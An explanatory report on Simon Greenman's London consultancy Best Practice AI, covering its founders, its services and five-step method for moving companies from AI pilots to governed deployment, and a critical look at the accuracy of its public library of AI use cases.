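# Simon Greenman and Best Practice AI: how the consultancy advises companies on adopting and governing AI

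## Who Simon Greenman is and what Best Practice AI does

Simon Greenman is a technology executive who co-founded the online map service MapQuest in the 1990s and now runs Best Practice AI, a London consultancy. The firm advises boards and senior managers on where to use artificial intelligence, and helps them build it and keep control of it afterwards. Greenman started the firm with Tim Gordon, a former chief executive of the Liberal Democrats, a British political party.

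In this work, a use case is a task to which a company could apply AI, such as screening insurance claims, described in general terms rather than for a particular company. A pilot is a limited trial. For example, an insurer might run a screening system on a few hundred claims while staff check every result. Deployment means putting the system into ordinary use, where a wrongly flagged claim leaves a customer unpaid. AI governance is the rules, roles and checks through which an organisation decides which AI to use, who is responsible for it and how to monitor it. Much of what Greenman's firm sells concerns moving from pilot to deployment and the governance a company needs beforehand.

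### The two founders

Greenman took a degree in computing and AI at the University of Sussex and joined Andersen Consulting, now Accenture, in 1990. He then joined a small company in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that made maps for CD-ROMs. In *A Road Map for AI*, a 2025 Brunswick Review interview, he recalled returning from an internet conference in 1995 determined to put the maps online. The team launched the site at seven in the morning on 5 February 1996. Users typed in an address and got a crude map and directions to print out, and within days the traffic had crashed the site.

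Greenman was one of several people behind MapQuest. Tech Launch Arizona (2019), the University of Arizona's commercialisation office, credits Barry Glick as its founder. Glick led the parent company, GeoSystems Global, and raised its venture capital. Greenman was vice-president of technology and products, according to *Simon Greenman*, his profile on the website of the speaking agency Champions Speakers. Most biographies call him a co-founder, though Best Practice AI's home page lists him as "Founder, MapQuest". He left in 1998, the year before the company floated on the stock market and AOL agreed to buy it for $1.1 billion.

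The agency says he co-founded MapQuest in 1994, while the consultancy says 1996. Both dates can be right, since GeoSystems split off from the printing company R.R. Donnelley in 1994 and the website launched in 1996.

Best Practice AI's account of its founders describes MapQuest as "one of the internet's first AI-enabled consumer products". That is a generous use of "AI". The label isn't baseless, because AI courses have long taught search problems like finding a good route through a road network. But such a search needs no learning from data, and it has little in common with the language models that most of the firm's clients are now asking about. MapQuest did give Greenman experience of running a new technology used by a very large public, and then of watching rivals overtake it. He told Brunswick Review that it became "a brand from American antiquity" within half a generation.

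He spent most of the next two decades in local directories and home services. Champions Speakers list him as head of internet at the directory publisher Dex Media from 2004 and managing director of online at European Directories from 2007. From 2013 he ran HomeAdvisor Europe, which matches householders with plumbers and roofers. He also had shorter spells at AOL, the marketing company Merkle and the loudspeaker maker Bowers & Wilkins, where he was interim marketing chief and chief digital officer. His career has involved getting established companies to change how they work, which is arguably closer to what the consultancy does now than his work at MapQuest was.

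Gordon began at the Financial Times and worked at the Boston Consulting Group. He then ran the Liberal Democrats from 2012 to 2017, including the party's last years in coalition government. Prospect's *Tim Gordon*, a magazine author page, confirms the party post and says he is a trustee of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The Org's *Tim Gordon*, a directory profile, adds that he chairs Full Fact's committee on automated fact-checking and that he too once held a senior post at European Directories.

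Broadly, Greenman brings knowledge of technology, and Gordon brings knowledge of institutions and policy. KDnuggets' *Simon Greenman*, a contributor page on a data science site, lists him as Head of AI and chief technology officer, although he now goes by managing partner or chief executive. Their public writing, collected in Best Practice AI's *Thought Leadership*, loosely follows the same split, though each sometimes covers the other's subjects. Gordon has written about elections, misinformation and the case for explainability statements, which are public documents explaining in plain language how an organisation's AI works. Greenman has written and spoken more about who will make money from AI and how companies should adopt it.

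Sources also differ on when the two men started the firm. Its home page gives 2018, while The Org dates Gordon's role to October 2017 and Greenman's speaking agency also gives 2017. *Tim Gordon*, a biography published by the business school INSEAD on INSEAD Knowledge, dates the start of his work advising on AI strategy and governance to 2018. They most likely set the firm up late in 2017 and took on advisory work the following year.

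### What the firm sells and what it gives away

Nearly everything on record about the firm's services comes from its own website. Because the website is also marketing, it is good evidence of what the firm offers but weak evidence of how well those services work.

Best Practice AI's *What we do* lists four services: strategy, build, govern and upskill. The strategy service is for leadership teams that have heard a lot about AI but can't decide what to do first. The consultants rank possible use cases, write a business case for the board and plan the order of work. They also inspect the AI of companies that clients want to buy, according to the firm's *Strategy & Advisory*. A seller may overstate the quality of its technology, or the buyer may inherit a regulatory problem.

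"Build" means that the firm will write the software itself or manage the people who do. Best Practice AI's *Delivery* also covers the choice of outside suppliers, for which the consultants draw up the requirements, run the tender and advise on the contract. A consultancy that recommends a project and then builds it has a stake in the recommendation, which matters to a client assessing the firm's independence. The firm presents combining the two roles as a strength ("Doing it with you") and does not discuss the conflict of interest.

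The consultants write a company's governance policies and check its systems against regulation. Best Practice AI's *Governance & Risk* also describes work on how much risk a board should accept and how to assess a system for bias. Training ranges from workshops for directors, who have to judge AI proposals without a technical background, to hands-on coaching for staff who have tried ChatGPT but use it badly. The firm connects its four services through a five-step method, which it explains in *How we work*.

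The firm claims more than 40 client organisations. Its home page names eight under the words "Trusted by":

- the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings
- HireVue, a maker of hiring software
- Healthily, a health app company
- Brintons, a carpet maker
- Fox Williams, a London law firm
- Argand Partners, a private equity firm
- YPO, a network of chief executives
- the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals, a US federal court

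The relationships behind these names vary. Best Practice AI's *Education & Enablement* lists YPO and the Tenth Circuit among the places where Greenman has given talks, so some of the names may reflect only a talk. The only client testimonial attributed to a named person comes from Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's former head of AI, who praises the firm's part in one of the Forum's guides for company boards. The firm worked with HireVue and Healthily on public explainability statements, so those two relationships are by far the easiest of the eight to check.

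Best Practice AI offers some of its work for free. It says its open library holds more than 600 use cases and 1,100 case studies, each describing one organisation's experience with AI. It also sends out a news digest every working day. According to the firm's *Insights*, software helps find the articles and people edit the result. The edition of 30 March 2026 drew on 52 articles, including reports of an investor's plan to overhaul US income tax and of technology chiefs blaming AI for layoffs. The firm makes its podcast, *The Age of Intelligence*, with INSEAD. Gordon presents it with Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor of technology and business at the school. INSEAD confirms this in Evgeniou and Gordon's *Can AI Help Build Smarter Humans?*, an episode it carried on its own podcast.

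Free material like this brings in clients, but it is also useful to people who never become clients, and it lets outsiders see how the firm thinks.

### Why AI projects fail, on the firm's account

Best Practice AI bases its services on the argument that too many AI projects fail because companies attend to the technology and neglect human judgment, leadership and governance. Typically, a company sees a tool work in a demonstration and runs a pilot, which goes well enough because a few keen people are watching it closely. Then the project stalls or goes wrong. Perhaps the task was never worth much to the business, the staff who would have to change their routine had no say, or nobody had the authority to accept the risk of an error. In its strategy material, the firm says that most pilots fail to scale, and that the choice of use case, the agreement of the people affected and the handling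 of change matter more to the outcome than the technology does.

Greenman told Brunswick Review that technology has to be valuable, usable and feasible, and that a lot of it fails because it meets only one or two of these criteria. He says ChatGPT met all three at once. He also says that good technology and a good business need different skills.

Best Practice AI publishes no count of failed projects by cause, which a real test of its diagnosis would need. The closest figure comes from Deloitte and Wharton, relayed in the March edition of the firm's daily digest, *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026). They found that companies put 93% of their AI budgets into technology and 7% into preparing their workforce. This split is consistent with the diagnosis, but it doesn't show which projects failed or why. Software and computing may simply cost more than workshops, so a lopsided budget could be sensible.

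Better support for this diagnosis comes from people with no stake in the firm. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, argues in *AI Policy's Missing Half* (2026) that organisational and management capacity determines whether an institution can absorb new tools. His example is South Cambridgeshire District Council, where planning officers had formed their own AI clubs. The officers chose the task, and researchers helped them design, deploy and maintain their own planning tools. This is a single case, described by someone whose university was involved, and it doesn't show that neglecting such capacity is the main cause of failure elsewhere. The diagnosis looks plausible and widely shared, but the problems it identifies are exactly those the firm sells services to fix.

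Three stated values follow from it. "Clarity over hype" means telling a client what AI can and can't do, based on evidence rather than a vendor's promises. "Responsibility over speed" means building in governance from the first day. The firm also offers working prototypes "in hours or days", which is compatible with this value as long as nobody mistakes a prototype for a deployment. "Leadership over automation" means leaving the client's managers able to make their own decisions about AI without relying on outside advice indefinitely, though a consultancy that did this would lose repeat business.

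Greenman argues for responsible AI on commercial grounds. He tells companies to make their AI trustworthy to customers and regulators, and to treat this as an "offensive move", an investment in long-term trust. In his experience, banks and healthcare companies, which are already heavily regulated, understand this fairly quickly, but some other industries are almost blind to the risks. He calls himself a techno-optimist, yet he thinks massive job losses are probable. He considers the EU AI Act, which places the strictest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, "quite a sensible approach".

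### Two arguments about public policy

Greenman had already made a version of the trust argument to governments in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. He did so in *Governments must build trust in AI to fight COVID-19*, an article for the World Economic Forum, whose author note lists him as a member of its Global AI Council, an advisory body. He pointed out that South Korea was tracing infections by combining card payments, phone locations, CCTV, facial scans and medical records, and that its daily deaths had stayed in single figures. He accepted that an emergency could justify such intrusion, but he worried about what would happen when the emergency dragged on.

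Singapore supplied the practical point. Over a million people had downloaded its voluntary contact-tracing app, but the app needed at least 75% of a population of 5.5 million, or more than four million people, to be effective. A voluntary system works only if most people join, and people who don't trust the system won't join. He therefore asked governments for six things:

- a time limit on the use of personal data, followed by deletion
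- a restriction to specific purposes, such as contact tracing
- equal treatment of all citizens, which depends on whose data goes into the system
- openness about what data the state uses and how its algorithms reach decisions
- a named, visible official who answers for the system
- oversight by parliament and by independent bodies

The limits on time and purpose restate familiar principles of data protection. The named official and the outside oversight are the kind of AI governance the firm now sells to companies. The article is short and doesn't address the hard question of how to decide when surveillance has gone too far, even with all six safeguards in place. It also assumes that safeguards produce trust, although people may never hear of them. Still, the checklist is concrete enough that a citizen could hold a government to it.

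His second argument, made in a 2023 Medium essay, was that Britain's ambitions to be an AI superpower "require action on AI adoption, not just words on AI safety". That November the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a meeting of governments on the dangers of the most powerful models. techUK (2023), the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the summit but, like Greenman, wanted more. It asked for help for the "long tail" of British businesses that lacked the skills, computing power and data to use AI at all, and knew of no government advice hub that met their needs.

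The strongest objection is that, on safety, governments needed to talk. An article on PoliticsHome before the summit warned that AI could help bad actors design biological and cyber weapons, that it does not stop at national borders, and that governments had no shared understanding of the danger. If so, they had to agree on what the danger was before they could do much about it together, and grants to small businesses would not help with that. Good governance within a company, such as an insurer's oversight of its claims system, also does not make it harder for someone else to misuse a frontier model.

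A milder objection, that people will not adopt AI they think is unsafe, hardly applies to Greenman, who had said much the same in 2020 and whose firm sells governance as a way to get AI adopted. The point about weapons does apply to him if the essay's title means that safety talks were a distraction. If "not just" is meant literally, the disagreement is only about how a government should divide its money and attention. His firm stands to gain from any policy that pushes companies towards AI, so the argument deserves close scrutiny, though that interest is not enough to reject it.

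British policy has since moved closer to his position. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 called for the country to lead in using AI as well as building it. In April 2026, Lawrence still thought the balance was wrong. He told a parliamentary committee that ministers had a policy for supplying AI, through computing capacity and partnerships with large foreign companies, but no strategy for the small firms, councils and hospitals that were supposed to use it. He wanted public trust and accountability treated as "adoption infrastructure".

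Two months later the government held a summit on AI adoption, with the stated aim of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of rich democracies. The event marked a deliberate shift "from ambition to adoption", according to techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026). In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), the technology secretary called AI "the defining technology of our lifetime" and said that winning on it meant dealing with the risks as well as seizing the opportunities. Eight "AI champions" have each written an action plan for their own industry. In the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans*, ministers welcomed the ideas and promised to consider them.

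## How the firm takes a company from trials to governed use

A company adopting AI has to choose which trials to run and decide when a trial is safe enough for ordinary work. Best Practice AI divides that job into five steps: assess, identify, prioritise, build and govern, and embed. It says most organisations spend six to twelve months talking before they build anything, and that its ready-made tools take a client "from uncertainty to production in weeks, not quarters".

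### The five steps

The **Assess** stage takes two weeks. The consultants examine the company's data, talent, governance, culture, and technology, and compare it with others in its sector. They then write a summary for executives, a list of gaps, and recommendations with time estimates. For an insurer that wants to screen claims, they might check whether old claim files are complete enough to test a system on (data) and whether anybody has the authority to switch the system off (governance). The firm says clients most often overestimate their data and underestimate the gaps in their governance. It does not publish how it scores each dimension.

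**Identify** starts from the firm's library of use cases. The consultants look for ones that suit the client's sector and departments, and a first session typically produces 15 to 30, with estimates of effort and return. An earlier version of Best Practice AI's website also describes a half-day workshop in which small groups of the client's managers propose uses for their own business and rate each one by impact and difficulty, to start choosing what to pilot. The workshop covers risk separately from this rating, in the opening lecture and in a 20-minute session after the groups present their ideas.

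**Prioritise** uses a matrix of 47 weighted criteria under four headings: value, feasibility, risk and strategic fit. The consultants adjust the matrix to the client's sector and size. The result is a ranked investment plan for the board. Best Practice AI says the process takes two days and replaces three to six months of internal workshops.

Two days is very little time to score 15 to 30 uses on 47 criteria. That requires between 705 and 1,410 separate judgments, or roughly 40 to 80 seconds for each over two eight-hour days. The schedule could work if the consultants drop weak candidates early or arrive with most of the scores filled in, though in the second case the client would mainly be approving outside estimates about its own business.

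**Build and govern** run side by side, so that nobody discovers a legal problem after the software is finished. While the company builds or buys the system, it adopts 14 governance controls from the firm's playbook. The firm does not publish the full list, but it names five subjects: risk classification, accountability for models, data ethics, regulation and explainability. The insurer would have to:

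- judge how much harm a wrongly refused claim does
- name a manager who answers for the system
- check that it may use customers' records in this way
- find out which legal duties apply
- be able to explain a refusal, perhaps through a public explainability statement

The firm says a client can put the playbook to work in four to six weeks. Policies and named roles could well be ready by then, but it takes longer to learn whether they work. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, by the business school professors Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), points out that a model can get worse after launch because the data it receives changes. Monitoring after launch is not among the five subjects, although Best Practice AI offers ongoing monitoring as part of its regulatory advice.

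Lanzolla and colleagues would also vary the controls from system to system. A credit-scoring model with fixed rules mostly needs thorough testing before launch. A fraud detector that keeps learning in use gradually drifts from the version that was tested, so the company also has to audit its results. If a system feeds many departments or other companies, someone has to map what depends on it, because a small error can spread. Best Practice AI's risk classification may sort systems in a similar way, but the firm has not published its categories.

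The **Embed** step is mostly training. Directors take a half-day or full-day programme on AI literacy, investment decisions and risk oversight, and can get coaching afterwards. Staff get more than 300 tested prompts (written instructions for AI tools) across 12 business functions. The firm doesn't say how long this step takes, apart from the directors' programme.

The published method also doesn't specify who makes the decisions at any of the five stages. Executives receive the readiness report and the board receives the investment plan, so presumably executives choose which gaps to close and directors approve the spending. The firm also designs governance committees, which could make some of these decisions. The omission matters most during build and govern, when someone has to decide whether a pilot has done well enough to be deployed. The method includes neither that person's title nor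 the test they should apply.

The stated times add up to six to nine weeks, excluding the time to build the system. None comes with published data. Best Practice AI says more than 30 organisations have used the matrix, but it does not report how many of their projects went into regular use, or how long similar companies took without it. It says teams with prompt libraries get value from AI three to five times faster, but cites no study. The testimonial at the top of its account of the method comes from an unnamed chief digital officer.

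### Scoring two invented projects

The firm's 47 criteria and their weights are not public, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose an insurer is comparing two uses of AI. One refuses doubtful claims without a person checking. The other summarises claim files for the staff who decide the claims. Managers score both from 1 to 5 under the firm's four headings, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

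| Heading | Weight | Automatic refusal | File summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.40 | 5 | 3 |
| Feasibility | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk (5 = safest) | 0.20 | 1 | 5 |
| Strategic fit | 0.15 | 5 | 3 |
| **Weighted total** | **1.00** | **3.95** | **3.65** |

Automatic refusal scores higher overall than the alternative, even with the worst possible score for risk. It scores 0.8 points lower on risk, but 0.8 higher on value and 0.3 higher on strategic fit.

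If the insurer gave risk more weight and shrank the other three weights in proportion, the summaries would outrank the other project once risk counted for more than about 26% of the total. But a different dangerous project could still rank first, because a weighted sum lets a good score under one heading make up for a bad one under another.

A pass-or-fail test on risk is safer. The insurer could reject any project that scores below 3 on risk before adding up the totals. Suppose it redesigns automatic refusal so that a member of staff must confirm each refusal. Value falls to 4, because staff time costs money, and risk improves to 3. The total is still 3.95, so the supervised and unsupervised versions tie on the weighted sum, and only the pass-or-fail test separates them. A manager who wants a project can still raise its risk score from 2 to 3, so someone with no stake in the project should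 set that score.

Having more criteria can make the problem worse. If all 47 had equal weight, each would count for about 2%, so a project with the worst possible score for unlawful discrimination would lose less than a tenth of a point out of five. Best Practice AI may well use a cut-off that it hasn't published. The risk classification in its playbook could serve as one, but in the published sequence the playbook comes fourth, after the ranking. A client would do better to ask for the classification before the scoring starts.

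### From experiment to accountable use

In an August 2025 interview with Brunswick Review, Greenman said he expected five to ten years of experiments, because nobody knows exactly what the tools will do. He advised people to get comfortable with that and with failure, since "not everything is going to work".

Greenman liked the EU AI Act's demand for audits to make sure that high-risk AI is safe and fair. He said AI was increasingly a matter for boards, both as a risk to oversee and as a question of strategy. He also said that careful users challenge the output and ask again, as they would with a junior colleague. As a cautionary example, he cited lawyers who file court briefs written with ChatGPT without realising that it is "a pattern engine" and not necessarily "a truth engine".

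Greenman does not tell the interviewer what an experiment has to achieve before a company relies on it, or who should approve it. He also discussed AI implementation with CIO.com in 2025, in an interview that Best Practice AI lists as *What CIOs need to know about responsible AI and the future of work*.

Two lenders offer examples of the missing step. Lanzolla and colleagues report that risk teams at one of them ran each new lending model on 100 existing client files before launch. The managers who knew those clients compared the model's recommendations with their own. Where the two differed, the model's developers investigated whether the difference reflected a real pattern or quirks in the data. The bank approved the model only when agreement was high enough and the staff understood the remaining differences. Sample reviews continued after launch.

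The other case concerns a bank's model for raising credit limits. Small changes in the inputs had unexpectedly altered an early version's decisions. The bank's analysts now write a "model card", a document covering data quality, the treatment of borderline customers and tests for bias. The model goes live only after an independent unit has reviewed the card and internal audit has then verified that everyone followed the steps.

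Both procedures include a test and a point at which someone can say no. Best Practice AI's published method describes neither, though its consultants may well set up something similar in practice. Banks have risk departments to do this work, while a carpet maker or a law firm would probably need a simpler version.

### The World Economic Forum's toolkits

The firm's best-known work on what boards should do is its part in the World Economic Forum's toolkits. Best Practice AI's *Resources* lists separate guides for boards, which oversee AI, for senior executives, who run it, and for procurement teams, who buy it.

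The Forum published the toolkits, and the firm describes its role in them differently in different places. Best Practice AI lists five "co-authored" toolkits among its achievements, but Greenman's biography on the same page describes him as a contributor to them. On its resources page, the firm says it "co-developed" the toolkit *Empowering AI Leadership*. Champions Speakers lists him as a team member on the board toolkit from 2018 and on the executive toolkit from 2020. According to the firm's list of publications, the Forum named the firm as a contributor in a 2020 press release.

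"Contributor" is the safest description of the firm's role in *Empowering AI Leadership*. It fits the testimonial from Kay Firth-Butterfield, who was in a position to know. She calls the firm "a key part of the team" but does not specify which parts of the guidance came from it.

### Whether weak governance keeps pilots from deployment

A 2025 study by MIT's NANDA project seems to support the firm's diagnosis. According to Boston University's *Moving Beyond AI Pilots*, the study found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. The article attributes this to organisations not being ready to use the models at scale, and says the obstacles are "almost never technical".

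The figure isn't enough to show that governance is to blame. It measures profit rather than deployment. A trial with a dozen staff would rarely show up in a large company's accounts even if it went well, and a system can enter daily use without changing profits much. Blaming governance would also require comparing well-governed companies with badly governed ones, and a single percentage doesn't provide that comparison.

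The article is more convincing on why pilots make a system look better than it is. Pilots tend to have small teams, clean data, a narrow scope and little accountability, and a company loses those advantages when it scales up.

INSEAD Knowledge gives an example of how that happens. A financial institution built an accurate credit-scoring model, then found when it went live that 30% of customer records lacked key fields. The article also identifies workflow as a cause, since work may actually run through WhatsApp groups and undocumented exceptions even when the official process looks orderly. INSEAD is the firm's podcast partner, so it is not a fully independent source, but its example points to missing data at least as much as to weak governance.

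The firm could reply, with some justification, that looking after data is part of governance, since someone should have been responsible for those records. But if governance includes data, staff habits and workflow, almost every failure except a bad model counts as a governance failure, and the claim becomes very hard to disprove.

The best case for the firm's view comes from Lanzolla and colleagues, who studied a global bank's fraud detection system. The predictions were technically sound, but alerts went to the wrong team or sat unresolved because nobody was responsible for the next step. Customer service sometimes contacted clients about alerts that the fraud team had not yet checked. The bank mapped the process and reassigned responsibility at each decision point. It gave fraud analysts clear authority to close weak alerts and had customer service wait for the fraud review. Delays and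 misdirected alerts fell, though the researchers give no figures.

This is good evidence that unclear responsibility can spoil a sound system. But the bank was already using the system, so weak governance damaged a deployment rather than preventing one. A panel reported in London Business School's *From pilots to practice* did say that trust, governance and readiness hold adoption back more than technology does, but this was informed opinion without data behind it.

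Counts of stalled pilots are also hard to interpret because good governance stops some pilots on purpose. If a lender tests a model on 100 files and rejects it, the pilot counts as stalled even though the governance worked. A fair test of the firm's claim would follow similar projects in companies with different controls and record why each one stopped. The evidence so far supports the broader point that organisational problems often undermine sound AI, but it does not establish that weak governance is the main reason pilots never reach deployment.

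### Human oversight when AI acts quickly or in many steps

Best Practice AI's *Our AI Ethics* promises systems that keep human judgment and oversight "at every critical decision point". Keeping that promise is easy enough while a company is choosing and planning projects, because people do that at their own pace, but it gets much harder once a system is running.

The stock exchange Nasdaq uses AI to watch for market manipulation, and Lanzolla and colleagues report that it can generate hundreds of high-risk alerts per second. Teams of compliance officers, data scientists and other experts review flagged activity, record their reasons and send the results back to the developers. Even so, surges in alerts can overwhelm them and make errors more likely. At 100 alerts a second, with one minute for each, a company would need 6,000 people reviewing at once. In practice, software has to filter and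 rank the alerts, so some of the critical decisions are about which alerts no one will review.

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, often by operating other software. An error in one step may look trivial at the time, and it can spread to other systems before anyone notices. Lanzolla and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a small fault in logistics software that is harmless alone but contributes to a breakdown when it coincides with a cyber incident at a payment company. A company that puts human checks only at the obviously important steps would miss such a fault.

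Checking every step also has limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. About 18% of its runs will contain an error. If a person checks every step and catches 80% of the errors, about 4% of runs will still contain one. If that person gets tired, or comes to trust the agent, and catches only 30%, the figure rises to about 13%. Each task also requires 20 checks, which may use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

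The quality of the checking matters as much as the number of checkpoints, and reliance on AI could lower that quality. Greenman asked in Brunswick Review whether people who rely on AI too much will lose their critical thinking, and how junior staff will gain experience if computers do the junior work. A company that automates its junior claims jobs may later run short of people who can recognise a bad decision.

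Companies have alternatives to human review at every point. At Microsoft, according to Lanzolla and colleagues, evaluators compare the outputs of high-stakes models with policies written by experts, and independent reviewers check where a system falls short. Automated monitors can do part of this kind of work and pass only the exceptions to people. This makes better use of human attention, but only if the monitors flag the right cases. The researchers accept that some errors will get through and emphasize finding and correcting them. They describe how oversight can work but don't measure how many errors human reviewers catch.

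Businesses haven't settled on a method for managing agents either. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* that business leaders at a technology conference in June were still discussing how best to manage systems designed to improvise. Best Practice AI's promise would be easier to assess if the firm said how it decides which of an agent's steps are critical and how many of them it expects one person to check.

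## The public library of AI use cases

Best Practice AI's consultants use the library to shortlist projects. It is also open to the public, so outsiders can inspect it more closely than any other part of the firm's method.

### How the library is organised

The library links its general use cases to case studies of particular organisations. Readers can browse by industry or by business function, such as finance or marketing. Best Practice AI says its *AI Use Case & Case Study Library* covers more than 40 industries and 18 functions.

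One of the broadest use cases is Best Practice AI's *Digitise and automate processes using Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*. RPA software copies a person's clicks and keystrokes, so a company can automate a routine job without replacing its old computer systems. The entry has a short summary, a business function (operations) and three benefit tags, for faster processes, fewer errors and job automation. Its "Description" field only repeats the title. The page also links to case studies, including one on the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. An older copy of the page links to case studies on Deutsche Bank and Barclays, and Best Practice AI's list of case studies also connects AXA UK and Accenture to this use case.

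The case studies are usually fuller. They have sections on context, the project and its results. The more technical ones also describe the type of AI and the data. Much of the text comes straight from news articles or research papers.

### Size and age

The library page lists 972 use cases, some dated May 2026. Elsewhere on its website, the firm still gives "600+" use cases and over 1,000 case studies. Those figures look outdated, but the library hasn't grown steadily. In 2019 slides, the firm already claimed over 700 use cases and 1,200 case studies (Best Practice AI, 2019), so it either removed some entries later or began to count more cautiously.

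Much of the recent growth probably came in one batch. Of the 25 use cases on the library's first page, 12 are dated 4 May 2026, though that page isn't a fair sample because the list is alphabetical. If the firm had about 600 use cases beforehand, the batch could contain as many as 370. The new entries cover tasks such as rewriting old software and searching legal documents.

Many of the older entries predate generative AI. They include a 2017 gift-buying chatbot for 1-800 Flowers and an IBM system that picked scenes for a film trailer. One title on *Risk*, Best Practice AI's page for the risk function, still describes facial recognition at the 2020 Tokyo Olympics as a plan. Old chatbot entries are a poor guide to what language models can do now, though a bank can still learn from an old fraud-detection project.

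At least five of the 12 new entries on the first page are based on Google customers. Several closely match *1,302 real-world gen AI use cases from the world's leading organizations* (Renner and Chaban, 2024), a customer list that Google last updated on 22 April 2026, 12 days before the new entries. For example, Best Practice AI's *Accelerate Credit Analysis with AI Balance Sheet Review* describes the Brazilian bank Banestes in almost the same words as Google's list, without citing it. Best Practice AI does credit Google in *Reduce Credit Approval Response Times with AI*, which reports that the Mexican lender Banco Covalto cut its response times by more than 90%.

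Two of the new titles claim more than their evidence supports. Best Practice AI's *Achieve 97% AI Adoption Through Measured Productivity Evidence* is about the credit bureau Equifax, where 97% of people in a trial wanted to keep their Gemini licences. That doesn't show how many used them, and people who join a trial may be keener than their colleagues. The firm also says 1,500 people took part, but Renner and Chaban give that figure for the help desk trial, in which 90% reported doing more work and doing it better. *Achieve 96% Employee AI Adoption in Workers Compensation Carrier* relies on a survey at one insurer, where 96% of surveyed staff reported saving time. The entry doesn't give the number surveyed.

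These two entries also blur the line between use cases and case studies. Each is really one company's result, filed as a use case.

### What the entries contain

Best Practice AI says that each use case comes with estimates of effort and return, implementation notes and common pitfalls, and that it updates the library continuously "from live deployments". Several public entries lack much of this information. The Banestes and Covalto entries, for example, have no effort estimate or pitfalls. Both have a "Benefits & ROI" field, but Banestes' contains no figures.

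Some older entries are unfinished. *Initially screening health insurance claims to detect incorrect claims* has a one-line description, no case studies and, under "Technology & data", the words "Risk fn?", apparently an editor's note about how to file the entry. The library's page for the risk function lists two relevant examples, but neither is linked to this entry. One is Direct Line's system for flagging fraudulent motor claims, which has a 75% hit rate, and the other is an insurer that processes claims 35% faster.

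The benefits field in Best Practice AI's *Optimise public resource allocation for urban development to improve quality of life* contains only "1.1", with no unit or explanation. The public text of the company's *Evaluate customer credit risk using application and other relevant data* includes a misspelt reminder to check its category.

Clients may see a fuller version, since the firm says every engagement starts with access to its whole toolkit. Best Practice AI's *Free resources to learn* describes the library more modestly, offering only "potential KPI impact", meaning the business measures a use might improve. The benefit tags roughly provide this, though a tag such as "Cost - Job automation" gives the kind of benefit but not its size. The firm calls its use cases "validated" but doesn't explain how it validates them.

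### The AXA UK entry

Best Practice AI's *AXA UK saves 18,000 people hours in six months by deploying bots* is one of the more complete case studies. The insurer used 13 robotic process automation (RPA) bots, mainly to match customers' letters and emails with the right claims records. Each match took a person about four minutes and a bot 42 seconds. The entry puts the saving at 18,000 hours, worth about £140,000.

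Each match saves 198 seconds, so the bots would have to process about 327,000 items to save 18,000 hours. That is roughly 2,500 items every working day for six months, and a large insurer might well receive that much post.

The £140,000 figure is harder to explain, because dividing it by 18,000 hours gives £7.78 an hour, just below the £7.83 legal minimum wage for workers aged 25 and over at the time. An employer would also pay for pensions, national insurance and office space, so its true cost per hour would be higher still.

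The reported saving of 18,000 hours seems to have begun as a projection. AXA UK's press release *Harry, Bert and Lenny* (28 January 2019) projected that three bots would save more than 18,000 hours a year. Harry had started in June 2018, and the other two had joined only at the end of that year. Computerworld then reported that AXA had 13 bots and had already saved 18,000 hours since the summer. Best Practice AI took most of its entry from that article, nearly word for word.

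Most likely, a full-year forecast was reported as a six-month result. If the bots saved 9,000 hours in six months, £140,000 works out at £15.56 an hour, a much more believable cost for office staff. Computerworld interviewed Simon Clayden, AXA's chief operating officer for technology, and may have got a new figure from him. But on AXA UK's dates, Harry was the only bot running for most of the second half of 2018. To handle 327,000 items in six months, a single bot would have had to run 21 hours a day, including weekends.

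Best Practice AI also left out the most useful part of the article, its return estimate and its account of the pitfalls. The firm says its library provides both. Clayden told Computerworld that the average return was twice the investment per robot. He compared the bots to toddlers that "require a lot of looking after" and said they were a long way from making decisions. Some of his IT staff worried that the bots were a temporary fix for ageing systems that AXA ought to replace. He also found that people with the right skills were scarce, and he was planning to add 50 to 100 more robots.

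### Two entries that report limits

The library includes failures as well as successes. One title describes the travel chatbot company 30SecondsToFly as struggling to scale up, and others cover a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car and the limits of Tesla's Autopilot. The firm's editors sometimes signal doubt about reported results, writing that a London bus operator "claims" to have cut collisions by 29% and that Accenture "purportedly" redeployed 40,000 staff.

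The entry on the online fashion retailer ASOS is the most informative of this kind. ASOS predicts each customer's lifetime value, which it defines as a year's purchases minus returns, to decide where to spend its marketing money. Its existing model used 132 hand-designed measures. Best Practice AI's *ASOS.com researchers demonstrate improved customer lifetime value predictions using neural networks* describes two attempts to improve it. One added a neural network to the existing model. A large enough network could beat the old model, but training costs rose so steeply with size that the researchers judged it impractical.

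The other attempt used extra information from the products customers had viewed. This improved the predictions, and the researchers planned to put it into ASOS's live system. According to the entry's full title, the researchers advised against implementation, but that applies only to the first method. A manager who read only the title would miss the improvement.

This is also the only case study in the older copy of its parent use case, Best Practice AI's *Model and predict customer lifetime value*. That copy has entries for business function, benefits, data and AI technologies, but none for industry or potential vendors. Its benefit tags are sales, demand and production forecasting. They don't include cost, the main finding of the one linked study.

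The other entry, *ANZ bank identifies high risk loans and predicts customer defaults*, summarizes a proof of concept, an early test of whether an idea works, although its title suggests a system in use. The Australian bank ANZ worked with the chipmaker Nvidia and Monash University to train a neural network on credit card data to predict who would fail to pay. The project used a million accounts and kept 200,000 to 300,000 of them back for testing.

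The model raised the bank's Gini coefficient from 0.78 to 0.82. It measures how well a score separates customers who default from those who don't, with 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. Given one customer of each kind, the old method would rank the defaulter as riskier about 89% of the time, and the new one 91%. That could be worth a lot to a big lender. But the team built and tested the system in five days, according to Computerworld's *ANZ eyes deep learning to help make better decisions about risk*, a detail the library omits.

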